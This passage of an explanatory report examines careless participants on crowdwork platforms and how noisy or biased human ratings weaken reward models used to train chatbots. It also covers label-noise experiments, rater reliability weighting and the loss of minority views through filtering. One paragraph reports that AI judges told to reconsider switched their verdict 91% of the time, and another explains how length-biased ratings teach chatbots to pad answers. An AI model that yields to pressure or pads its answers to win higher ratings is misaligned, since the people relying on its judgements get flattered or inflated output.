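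The list compensated for MTurk's uninformative approval rates. Researchers rejected only 0.5% of the 40 million MTurk submissions that went through CloudResearch, and nearly half of the researchers had never rejected one.

The approved workers gave much better answers. About 300 people from each list and 300 ordinary MTurk workers with approval rates of at least 95% took the same survey. One question asked what they would pay for a soft drink, and 3% of approved workers gave an implausible price of more than $20, compared with 36% of blocked workers and 19% of ordinary workers.

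Independent researchers found a similar advantage. In Douglas and colleagues' comparison, a person from the approved list cost nine cents more than an ordinary MTurk worker, and more than twice as many people from the list met the standard. Gupta and colleagues paid 22 cents more per approved worker. About 12% of these workers chose the option that was worse for everyone at least once, compared with 37% on MTurk, and the approved list was the only online source in which people clearly cooperated more when betrayal paid less.

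MTurk's closure has made this list obsolete, but companies still sell the same kind of vetting. DeLuca, presenting for CloudResearch in 2026, describes a system that checks people from any panel before and during a survey, removes those who fail, and replaces them at no cost to the buyer.

### What Prolific's refund guarantee covers

Prolific's guarantee covers submissions from AI agents. If its bot check marks a submission "low authenticity", the researcher receives twice the cost of that submission, including the platform fee and any VAT, in credits for future studies. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the offer applies to studies published after 31 March 2026 that use the bot check and one of four survey tools. Researchers in Italy, Spain and Brazil are not eligible.

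Under the guarantee, Prolific accepts only its own bot check as evidence, so a researcher gets nothing for an agent that the check misses. The guarantee also doesn't cover "mixed" results or people who paste in text from a chatbot.

The guarantee doesn't cover careless people either, and they are probably a much larger expense. Suppose 1,000 submissions cost $5.33 each and the check flags 1% of them, which would be a high rate for a vetted panel. The researcher receives about $107 in credits. If another 5% of the submissions come from careless people, the researcher spends $267 on those with no refund. The guarantee gives Prolific a financial reason to keep detectable agents out, but it does little to lower the cost of a usable rating.

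### What a low exclusion rate can hide

In the two-stage example, the researcher could truthfully report that 480 people completed the main study and that the exclusion rate was zero, even though 520 of the 1,000 people recruited never reached the final data. With an approved list, even the researcher does not see most of this loss. CloudResearch had blocked 39% of the workers it assessed before they could open a study limited to the list.

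Vetting people in advance does not remove the bias that exclusion can cause. If a check is harder for older people, they will be just as underrepresented when it is used a week earlier. The two-stage method can add to this bias, because people who have time to come back may differ from those who do not.

It is unclear how much CloudResearch's approved list changed the make-up of samples. Douglas and colleagues drew their MTurk and approved-list samples from the same marketplace and applied the same approval filter to both. Women made up 36% of the MTurk sample and 51% of the approved one, and the share of participants with at least a four-year degree was 82% in the MTurk sample and 65% in the approved one. Other data show a much smaller gender difference, with women making up 54% of ordinary MTurk workers and 60% of approved ones. Some of the apparent change may come from removing false or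 random answers about gender and education.

The approved workers were also very experienced. The typical one reported taking 40 surveys in the previous week, compared with 15 for the typical MTurk worker and about 14 on Prolific. People who take so many surveys may read instructions well, but they may also recognise common questions and react to them differently from someone seeing them for the first time.

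A study that uses vetted participants should report how they were selected. A two-stage study should give the rule for passing the baseline study and report how many people took it, how many passed, and how many returned for the main study. If the participants came from a platform's own vetted list, the researcher can at least name the filter and the date, since the company may change its criteria.

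### What workers lose

Vetting is cheap for researchers partly because workers spend time on it for little or no money. At $8 an hour, Prolific's minimum screen-out payment of $0.14 covers 63 seconds. A two-minute screener that pays the minimum comes to $4.20 an hour, about half of what Prolific requires for a completed study. In the quota example, more than 8,000 people would spend time on a study they could not join. A paid baseline study is fairer because people receive the full fee even if they are not invited to the main study.

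A wrongful rejection denies a worker the fee and lowers their approval rate. Someone with one rejection in 50 submissions has an approval rate of 98% and needs 50 more approvals in a row to reach 99%. The same rejection makes almost no difference to someone with 5,000 submissions. Filters that require a high approval rate therefore penalise newcomers for a single rejection, even though the researcher may have been at fault.

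In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 22% of MTurk workers said that a researcher had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. The workers themselves judged whether the rejections were unfair, and some may have been careless. Turkopticon, an organisation that campaigns for MTurk workers, petitioned in 2022 against the harm from mass rejections.

Strict rejection can also damage the researcher's reputation. Workers share reviews of researchers, and 36% of those in the survey said a researcher's approval rate affected whether they started a task. Careful workers have the most to lose from an unfair rejection, so they may be the first to avoid a researcher who rejects many people.

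### Whether researchers should reject more work

Researchers have good reasons to reject more of the careless submissions. In the first cost example, 350 of every 1,000 people who completed the study received $4 each for data the researcher could not use. That $1,400 could have raised the pay of the 600 participants with usable data from $4 to $6.33. Paying everyone also hides careless workers from other researchers because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, accounts that produce poor data can keep a low rejection rate.

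The argument against strict rejection is that checks sometimes flag careful workers, who then lose their pay. In the earlier example with 5% careless participants, 95 of the 130 people the rule flagged had answered carefully. At $4 each, rejecting all 130 would save the researcher $693 including fees, but $507 of that would come from careful workers' submissions. Those 95 people would lose a total of $380 in pay, and each would have a rejection on their record.

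Which argument is stronger depends on the evidence against the worker. Text copied from another participant justifies a rejection far better than one failed attention check or a fast completion time. When the evidence is weaker, researchers can pay the worker and exclude them from their future studies with a private list. But wrongly adding someone to a shared exclusion list can do more harm than a single rejection, because it shuts them out of every study that uses the list.

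Huang and colleagues recommend explaining every rejection and using paid qualification tasks before a large study, so that fewer people fail during the main task. Such qualification tasks are much the same as two-stage recruitment. A careful worker who fails a three-minute qualification task still gets paid and has no rejection on their record, but can't earn money from the main study.

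## What careless ratings do to a reward model

Careless ratings weaken the preferences that a reward model learns, so a developer needs more comparisons to train it equally well. This is most of the harm when careless raters click at random. But if they favour something easy to spot, such as the longer answer, the reward model learns to favour it too, and collecting more data does not correct that bias.

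### Where developers still use human preferences

AI developers still pay people to compare answers in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes engaging workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material it used in post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 is less specific and mentions information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate.

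Human preferences are now only one source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. In maths and coding, software can often check whether an answer is correct, so nobody has to rate it. For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric, have an AI model judge an answer on each criterion, and combine the results into one score. AI models can also compare answers in place of human raters. According to Toloka, a company that sells training data, Anthropic says the principles it publishes for Claude help generate preference rankings.

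Outsiders cannot tell how much of a model's training still depends on paid raters. Anthropic's description of this work does not include the number of workers or ratings, and Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* finds that Google does not fully disclose how it acquires its data. Careless ratings probably matter most for qualities that software cannot check, such as tone or the usefulness of advice.

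### How random clicks shrink a preference

The Bradley–Terry formula from the first section can also be used to estimate the difference between two answers' reward scores from raters' preferences. If a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the estimated difference is ln(p/(1 − p)). When 80% of careful raters prefer A, the difference is 1.39.

Now suppose that a share c of the raters flips a coin. The share choosing A becomes

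observed share = (1 − c)p + c/2

If 30% of raters choose at random, the observed share drops from 80% to 71%, and the estimated difference drops from 1.39 to 0.90. The developer then needs about 42 comparisons instead of 19 to have an 80% chance of telling this preference from an even split. Careless answers have a similar effect on power in a two-group experiment.

Coin-flippers do not change which answer most people choose, so with enough data the reward model would still score A above B. But they shrink large differences in score much more than small ones. With 30% coin-flippers, at most 85% of ratings can favor any one answer, so no estimated difference can exceed 1.73. When 99% of careful raters prefer one answer, the estimated difference falls from 4.60 to 1.68. When 55% do, it falls only from 0.20 to 0.14. The reward model therefore underestimates how bad the worst answers are.

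Careful raters are inconsistent too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, excluded 151 of 972 judgements (16%) for failed attention checks, missing answers or other odd behaviour. When participants judged 75 pairs again in a later session, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. A careful rater who chooses one answer with 80% probability each time would agree with themselves at exactly this rate (0.8² + 0.2²). Participants who had called one answer "much better" chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better".

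*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings come from people who have no preference between the two answers. In the data, these honest guesses look the same as careless clicks. Excluding these raters would achieve little, since their replacements might also have to guess.

### When careless raters share a habit

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers because they look more helpful, among the common errors in preference data. A rater who barely reads can still see which answer is longer. The table shows how a preference shared by 80% of careful raters changes if the careless 30% always choose the longer answer.

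| Raters | Share choosing the better answer | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 80% | 1.39 |
| 30% flip a coin | 71% | 0.90 |
| 30% choose the longer answer, which is better | 86% | 1.82 |
| 30% choose the longer answer, which is worse | 56% | 0.24 |

If the two answers are equally good, 65% of raters choose the longer one, and the reward model learns to score it 0.62 points higher for its length alone. If the shorter answer is better but fewer than 71% of careful raters prefer it, most ratings favour the worse answer. More ratings from the same people would only reinforce the error. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to pad its answers. The same could happen with a confident tone or any other feature that people notice at a glance.

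Carelessness can also reduce one group's influence. Suppose half of the raters are under 30 and 70% of them prefer answer A, while 70% of the older raters prefer B. If everyone is careful, the ratings split evenly. If 40% of the younger raters and 10% of the older ones choose at random, 53% of all ratings favour B. The younger group then has two-thirds as much influence as the older one, although the developer has excluded nobody.

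Removing all the careless raters and no one else does not solve this, because it leaves 60 younger raters for every 90 older ones, and 54% of the remaining ratings favour B. Counting each remaining younger rater 1.5 times would restore the tie, subject to the usual limits of weighting. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect in a real reward model.

### Experiments with deliberately noisy labels

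Researchers usually study label noise by corrupting the labels in an existing dataset and training a reward model on the result. Some swap the preferred and rejected answers, and others replace labels with random ones. A rater who chooses at random picks the wrong answer half the time, so swapping 10% of the labels has about the same effect as having 20% of raters choose at random.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion, on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs of answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomised labels and tested the resulting reward model on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a model scores the better answer higher.

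| Experiment | Corrupted labels | Equivalent share of coin-flippers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | 10% swapped | 20% | Fell by 0.9 points |
| Wu, smaller model | 30% swapped | 60% | Still above 61% |
| Wu | 50% swapped | 100% | About 50% (chance) |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | None | 0% | 84.3% |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | 50% random | About 50% | 75.7% |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | 100% random | 100% | 53.2% |

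Wrong labels lower accuracy slowly because it depends only on which answer gets the higher score. The average gap between the two scores shrinks much faster. In Wu's experiment, the gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. For weak preferences, the coin-flipper formula predicts that it halves at 25%, between these two results. A developer who looked only at accuracy could miss considerable noise in the labels.

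To see how noise affects a chatbot's output, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and when half were swapped there was no improvement. Yet every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so a rising reward score is poor evidence that a chatbot is getting better.

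Wu's experiments measure the effect of adding noise to HH-RLHF labels that were already noisy. According to Anthropic's 2022 account of the dataset, quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the company did not filter workers by label quality, apart from banning a few who provided very poor data. When Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to judge pairs from the dataset, they agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time.

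The noise also made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Wu swapped labels at random, so the swaps could not have taught the models to score long answers higher. They weakened the other signals, which left length with more influence. This suggests that even raters who click at random could make a reward model rely more on shortcuts such as length, although Wu did not test careless raters directly.

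Errors do the most harm when they consistently favor the worse answer. Wu also swapped every label among the 30% of pairs with the smallest gap in scores, which nearly destroyed the reward model's signal. Swapping the 30% with the largest gap did much less damage. Raters who choose at random would not reverse every close comparison, so this test exaggerates the harm they do. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated milder noise, with raters who sometimes chose the worse answer, more often when the two were close. The noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the trend in the results kept the same shape. The researchers suspect that such errors average out with more comparisons.

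High error rates can also mean that raters and researchers are judging different things. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human choices contradicted the programmed reward 60% of the time in one simulated robot task and 55% in another. Random choices would contradict it about 50% of the time, so the raters were probably judging something the reward didn't measure.

Less evidence exists on whether filtering helps, and most of it concerns filtering pairs of answers rather than raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to a smaller dataset brought almost no improvement, while performance rose steadily when people and AI models curated the pairs. A reward model with eight billion parameters, trained on 290,000 curated pairs (1.8% of the total), beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Each human annotation cost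 between $0.10 and $0.70, a range that includes the 25.5 cents per usable rating in the earlier example. Curation can remove uninformative pairs as well as wrong labels, so this result does not show how much careless raters contributed to the problem.

### Excluding careless raters

Excluding careless raters restores much of a weakened preference if the checks are accurate. The rule in the earlier power example caught 80% of careless people and wrongly removed 10% of careful ones. In a pool with 30% coin-flippers, that rule cuts their share to 9%, and the estimated difference rises from 0.90 to 1.23, close to the true 1.39.

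Excluding careless raters helps more if they share a habit. If they all choose the longer answer, at least 71% of careful raters must prefer the shorter one for the reward model to learn that preference. The same exclusion rule lowers this threshold to 55%. Exclusion can therefore be worthwhile for preference data even when it adds little statistical power.

Comparison tasks can also include a pair of identical items as a natural attention check. In *Can we trust online crowdworkers?*, Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two animated characters moved more like a human. Two of the 21 comparisons used identical videos, so an attentive rater should have seen no difference. A study of AI answers could similarly show the same answer twice, provided that raters can choose "about the same". The researchers found that preferences did not differ between participants in a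 laboratory, on Prolific and on MTurk, but 24 people per group is too few to rule out a modest difference.

A fluent explanation doesn't prove that a rater chose carefully, so asking raters to explain their choices is a limited check. In Wu's study on Prolific, participants chose between two answers and then had to justify their choice, but on some trials the page showed the answer they had rejected. They noticed only 9% of 200 such swaps and wrote a justification in the other cases. Ordinary rating tasks don't swap answers, so this result doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong.

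### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Developers can also keep all raters and give more weight to the reliable ones. Standard training ignores who gave each rating, as *PEBS* (2026) points out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common alternative that gives each rater a reliability parameter β and multiplies the difference in reward between two answers by it. A rater who chooses at random has a β of zero, and one who nearly always chooses the higher-scoring answer has a large β.

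Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability from how raters vote on the same pairs. Their method

1. uses the votes to estimate how likely it is that A is better, B is better or the two are tied;
2. compares each rater's votes with these estimates to work out how often that person gets each kind of pair right;
3. estimates the true preferences again, trusting the more accurate raters more; and
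4. repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

The method then drops the ties and gives pairs more weight in training when reliable raters agree on them. The researchers tested it on MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs rated by 227 people. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two experts and two crowdworkers rated each pair. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on the preferences without a separate reward model. AI judges compared the trained model's answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks.

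| How the developers used the ratings | Wins on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Wins on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| Every vote counts equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, without the pairs raters felt least sure about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Estimated reliability | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Estimating reliability helped more than removing the least confident ratings, but the gains over equal voting were under three points. A different chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored slightly lower on Arena-Hard with the method (77.1%) than without it (78.2%). Part of the benefit may come from discarding data, since the method classed 29% of pairs as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under equal voting.

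A low reliability score is poor grounds for excluding someone. Many of the lowest scores in MultiPref belonged to people who had rated too few pairs for a stable estimate. The score also measures agreement with other raters, so a careful person with unusual tastes can look unreliable.

Many datasets do not allow this kind of analysis. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference data does not reliably include rater IDs. HelpSteer2, another dataset that Huang, Zong and colleagues used, has none, so they treated all ratings in the same position as coming from one person.

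Without IDs, a developer can still correct for an overall error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of preference training that subtracts the expected effect of flipped labels. It gives a flip rate of 5% to 20% for most real data, equivalent to 10% to 40% coin-flippers. In the example with 30% coin-flippers, the same idea recovers the true share: (0.71 − 0.15)/0.70 = 0.80.

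This correction works only if the errors are random. If the careless 30% chose the longer, worse answer, it would only raise the observed 56% to 59%, far below 80%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argue that real errors depend on the content of the pair and propose methods that allow the error rate to vary.

### Collecting more labels for each pair

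Having several people rate the same pair reduces the effect of any one careless person. In the running example, with 30% coin-flippers in the pool, a single rating favours the better answer 71% of the time, a majority of three 80%, and a majority of five 85%. Three ratings from this pool are about as accurate as one from a careful person, but they cost three times as much.

Two raters often disagree, which leaves no majority. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined a dataset in which two experts rated each item, and they disagreed 50.1% of the time. A third rating would break many of these ties, but it would not correct a bias that raters share. If 65% of raters choose the longer of two equally good answers, a majority of five raters will choose it 76% of the time.

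The developer could instead spend the money on rating new pairs of answers. A reward model already averages over many similar pairs, so new pairs are probably a better use of the money when rating errors are random, but experiments have not yet settled this. A sensible compromise is to collect one rating for most pairs and several for a small share, which is enough to estimate how reliable the regular raters are.

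### AI labels as a substitute

AI labels save a lot of time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a rate of 2,000 to 3,000 human annotations a week. At that rate, labelling a dataset the size of HH-RLHF would take more than a year.

AI labels can also train a model as well as ordinary crowdworkers' labels do. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a very small language model to label pairs from HH-RLHF, then trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model was 66.7% accurate as judged by a separate reward model, compared with 65.7% after training on the human labels. Using only the 30% of labels that the small model was most confident about raised this to 70.0%. Some of that gain may come from choosing easier pairs, and the small model had already learned from human preferences.

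For tasks with written definitions, recent AI models agree with careful people about as well as those people agree with each other. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 13 AI models, three PhD students and 165 crowdworkers classified political texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the students averaged 0.61 with each other on the seven clearer tasks. All but the oldest AI model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students, while the crowdworkers agreed with the students less. The texts that people disagreed about among themselves also tended to be the ones that the AI models disagreed about. Better instructions for one task raised agreement among the students from 0.27 to 0.64. If the instructions were the problem, filtering could not have produced that improvement.

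AI judges seem less willing than people to call two answers equal. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had AI judges and people compare a chatbot's answers to 150 prompts before and after training. The AI judges preferred the trained version in 63% of cases and called 23% ties, while people preferred it in 51% and called about 41% ties. Without ties, the trained version won 83% of the time with AI judges and 85% with people. Either set of ratings would have led the developer to the same decision, but the AI judges' ratings made the improvement look more noticeable than it was to people.

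Agreement between AI models is weaker evidence. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had three other AI models repeat its main judge's work, and 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same. The models may have similar training and make the same mistakes, so this does not show that lawyers would agree. AI judges can also be easy to sway. When Wu told 13 of them to reconsider because the other answer was much better, the typical model switched its choice 91% of the time, though some of these models are now well over a year old and a developer would not normally argue with a judge.

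Testing whether an AI judge agrees with people requires careful human ratings. If a judge agrees with careful raters 90% of the time, but 30% of the raters in the test choose between two answers at random, its measured agreement is only 78%. Careless ratings are more misleading when the careless raters share a habit. Suppose careful raters' choices are unrelated to length, but the careless 30% always choose the longer answer. An AI judge that always chooses the longer answer would then agree with 65% of the human ratings and appear to have some skill.

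The test data can be much smaller than the training data. With 400 independent comparisons, a developer can measure an agreement rate of 80% to within about four percentage points. At that size, the developer can afford to pay raters well, check them closely and have several of them judge each pair. Some tasks have exact answers that an expert could supply at a higher price. For these, *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) proposes a method for dividing a fixed budget between exact labels and people's comparisons of AI outputs.

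## When filtering removes real disagreement from preference data

Developers often try to remove careless raters from preference data by excluding people who disagree with everyone else. This works fairly well when one answer is plainly better. But people also rate AI answers for tone, harm and political balance, where careful raters can hold opposite views, so the filter may also exclude careful raters who are in the minority.

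### Why agreement is a poor measure of care

Suppose 100 people each compare 20 pairs of AI answers. In ten pairs, one answer is plainly better. In the other ten, both answers are competent, but one is cautious and the other is blunt. Sixty-four people prefer caution, 16 prefer bluntness, and 20 choose at random every time. The other 80 pick the better answer, or the style they prefer, 90% of the time.

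| | Agrees with the majority on all 20 pairs | Agrees on the ten clear pairs | Makes the same choice when a pair is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers caution | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Prefers bluntness | 50% | 90% | 82% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

People who prefer bluntness agree with the majority exactly as often as the coin-flippers. If the developer removes everyone who agrees that rarely, the 64 people left choose the cautious answer 90% of the time. The true figure for all 80 careful people is 74%, and keeping the coin-flippers would have given 69%. Filtering therefore increases the error from five percentage points to 16. A reward model trained on the filtered ratings would learn a score difference of 2.20 between the two styles, about twice the correct 1.05.

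If all 20 pairs had been about caution, the minority would have agreed with the majority only 10% of the time and looked much worse than the coin-flippers. The clear pairs and the repeated pairs separate the two groups properly because neither depends on which style a person likes.

OpenAI chose the labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked AI answers. The researchers aimed for about 75% agreement with their own judgements, but they applied this cutoff flexibly and also considered candidates' writing. They hired about 40 contractors.

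Screening labellers for agreement with researchers can remove real disagreement, just as screening for agreement with a majority can, and researchers may be a much less varied group than the public. However, the screening test does not seem to have made the InstructGPT labellers unusually alike. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with 77% in a separate group that had not taken the test. Both groups came from the same suppliers, so they may already have had similar views.

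### Test items, explanations and identical ratings

A test item is much safer if no sincere opinion could lead someone to the wrong answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used such items to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In one test, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project. One of the four answers was an essay, and the others were a recipe, a joke and a text about a Mediterranean cruise. Hardly anyone who read them would prefer the recipe, whatever their values.

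All annotators had to complete ten training tasks before the main collection, and about 9% of the tasks in this phase were attention tests. The researchers removed individuals who failed two or more. They also divided annotators into groups of 500 from the same country and language, and held back each group until the group as a whole had passed at least 85% of its tests.

Written explanations are a more mixed check. They can protect a minority view, because an auditor can see that someone chose an answer about grief because it affirmed their faith, rather than at random. During training, annotators explained every choice, and auditors graded a sample of the explanations. A group could move on only if at least 85% were rated medium or high quality. In the main phase, annotators explained 28% of their choices, and the researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied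 text or seemed to be using AI.

But all explanations had to be in English so that the same staff could audit every country, even though 66% of the comparisons were in other languages. Someone who read four Hindi answers carefully might explain the choice in short, awkward English and receive a low grade. Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the English requirement may have made it harder to recruit people with less education. They removed more than 350 people for failing several checks, which is about 9% of annotators if the count of 3,603 excludes them.

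Researchers can easily mistake sincere identical ratings for disengagement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited people on Prolific in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, took less than five minutes, or gave the same rating on all five qualities, which they took as a sign of disengagement. These rules removed about 25% of the people recruited and left 1,095, which implies they recruited about 1,460.

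Choosing "strongly agree" five times is suspicious because it describes an answer as both toxic and helpful, although choosing "disagree" five times makes sense for an answer that is inoffensive but useless. The participants who remained after filtering also gave many seemingly contradictory ratings. Of the answers they rated as emotionally aware, they rated 21% as toxic and 34% as stereotypically biased. Ali and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people can see good and bad qualities in the same answer, which is also a reason to be careful about excluding people for identical ratings.

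The rule also misses random clickers, who would give five identical ratings to only one answer in 625. It would be more reliable if it required the same pattern on several answers. A person who chooses "disagree" for all 25 ratings is far more likely to be careless than someone who chooses it for all five ratings of one dull answer.

### How much of the disagreement is real

Some of the disagreement that remained after these exclusions varied with participants' gender, politics and race. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating. For example, if half of White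 participants rated an answer at or above a certain level of emotional awareness, 44% higher odds would mean that 59% of Black participants did.

Careless agreement is unlikely to explain the differences by politics and ethnicity. People who agree with everything would also have given higher ratings for toxicity and bias, but these groups did not differ significantly on either.

Even so, a rater's group is weak evidence of whether an unusual rating is sincere. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. Within each group, agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Women disagreed with each other almost as much as raters overall did.

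Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, found something similar when 100 people on Prolific rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. The study focused on borderline requests, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often links to self-harm. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But personal traits explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the requests.

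A better sign that people had real views is that AI models predicted their ratings more accurately when the researchers adapted the models to each person. If people had clicked at random, their past ratings would not have helped predict their next ones. Some of the improvement could come from learning that a person tends to use high numbers, which is weak evidence of their values.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, shows that the choice of raters can change which AI model ranks highest. They recruited 1,500 people on Prolific in late 2023, including samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate country studies so that the countries with the most workers would not dominate. Everyone spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

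Participants first described their background and values. They then had about six conversations with AI models: two about anything they liked, two about their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four different models answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", without seeing a number. They then continued with the model they rated highest, choosing between two of its answers at each turn.

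One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of 100 Americans choosing one model for everybody. All-White panels chose models that suited the US sample as a whole at least as well as those chosen by representative panels, but suited non-White participants less well. Average satisfaction can therefore hide lower satisfaction among a minority. The most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time it appeared, so preferring another model was little evidence of carelessness.

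### Training on disagreement instead of removing it

Ali and colleagues also tested how group differences and the treatment of disagreement affect a trained model. They trained seven language models, with one billion to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of their ratings and had an AI judge score all the answers. Models trained on women's ratings were about three percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Answers were about five points more emotionally aware when models were trained on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', or on White participants' ratings rather than Black participants'.

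How disagreement was handled mattered more. The table shows how much each version of the data reduced toxicity compared with models that received no extra training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

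Requiring full agreement worked worst, probably in large part because it left only about 15% of the answers. But the amount of data can't explain every difference between the methods, because averaging the ratings worked much better than using one person's rating, even though both leave a single rating per answer.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging would also help if the disagreement were mostly careless error, because random errors partly cancel out. The experiment gives developers a good reason to keep disputed answers, though it cannot separate sincere minority views from noise. It also measured the trained models' toxicity, and a less toxic model may not suit the people whose ratings differed from the majority's.

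### Raters who contradict themselves

Comparing a rater's answers with each other avoids the main problem with measuring agreement between raters, since someone can hold an unusual view consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this with the ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Besides the raters mentioned earlier who have no preference, they describe raters who form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

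They first looked for similar items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They then applied stricter definitions for PluriHarms.

| What counted as inconsistent | Dataset | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical items rated at least 15 points apart | PRISM | 136 of 683 | 20% |
| Similar requests rated at least 15 points apart | PluriHarms | 240 of 673 | 36% |
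| Equivalent requests rated more than 30 points apart | PluriHarms | 47 of 281 | 17% |
| A worse request rated more than 15 points less harmful | PluriHarms | 31 of 392 | 8% |

The stricter rates are more informative for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of similar requests. In four of those pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request more harmful, so a rater who scored the two 15 points apart may have been reading carefully. Under the stricter definitions, 78 of the 673 comparisons (12%) were inconsistent. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another such request.

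The 20% figure for PRISM should also be treated with caution, because only 44 of the 136 cases involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. Ghafouri and colleagues read these 44 and judged that 25 reflected no real preference. One person had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed 14 others as preferences formed on the spot, four as confusion or careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. These labels are the researchers' interpretations, and participants may have judged the greeting against the other answers on the screen.

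The typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, but this figure is a poor estimate of how often people contradict themselves. It seems to come from a different and much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, which apparently matched prompts but not answers. Participants saw up to four answers to the same opening message, so most pairs in such a pool would compare different answers to one question, and a careful person should often rate those differently.

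### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

To decide whom to filter out, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and each theme with at least five requests:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of ratings drawn at random from that person

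A ratio near zero means the person rated everything in the theme about the same. A ratio of 1 means the ratings varied as much within the theme as in a random selection. Ghafouri and colleagues treat low ratios as evidence of more valid preferences.

That interpretation is doubtful because PluriHarms deliberately includes requests of different severity. Suppose every theme has six requests, ranging from harmless to extreme, and a careful person rates them 5, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95. This person's ratio is about 1.2, slightly worse than the 1.0 expected from random clicking. Someone who rates everything about children 95 and everything about privacy 40 has a ratio of zero, so the measure may favor people who react to the topic and ignore the details.

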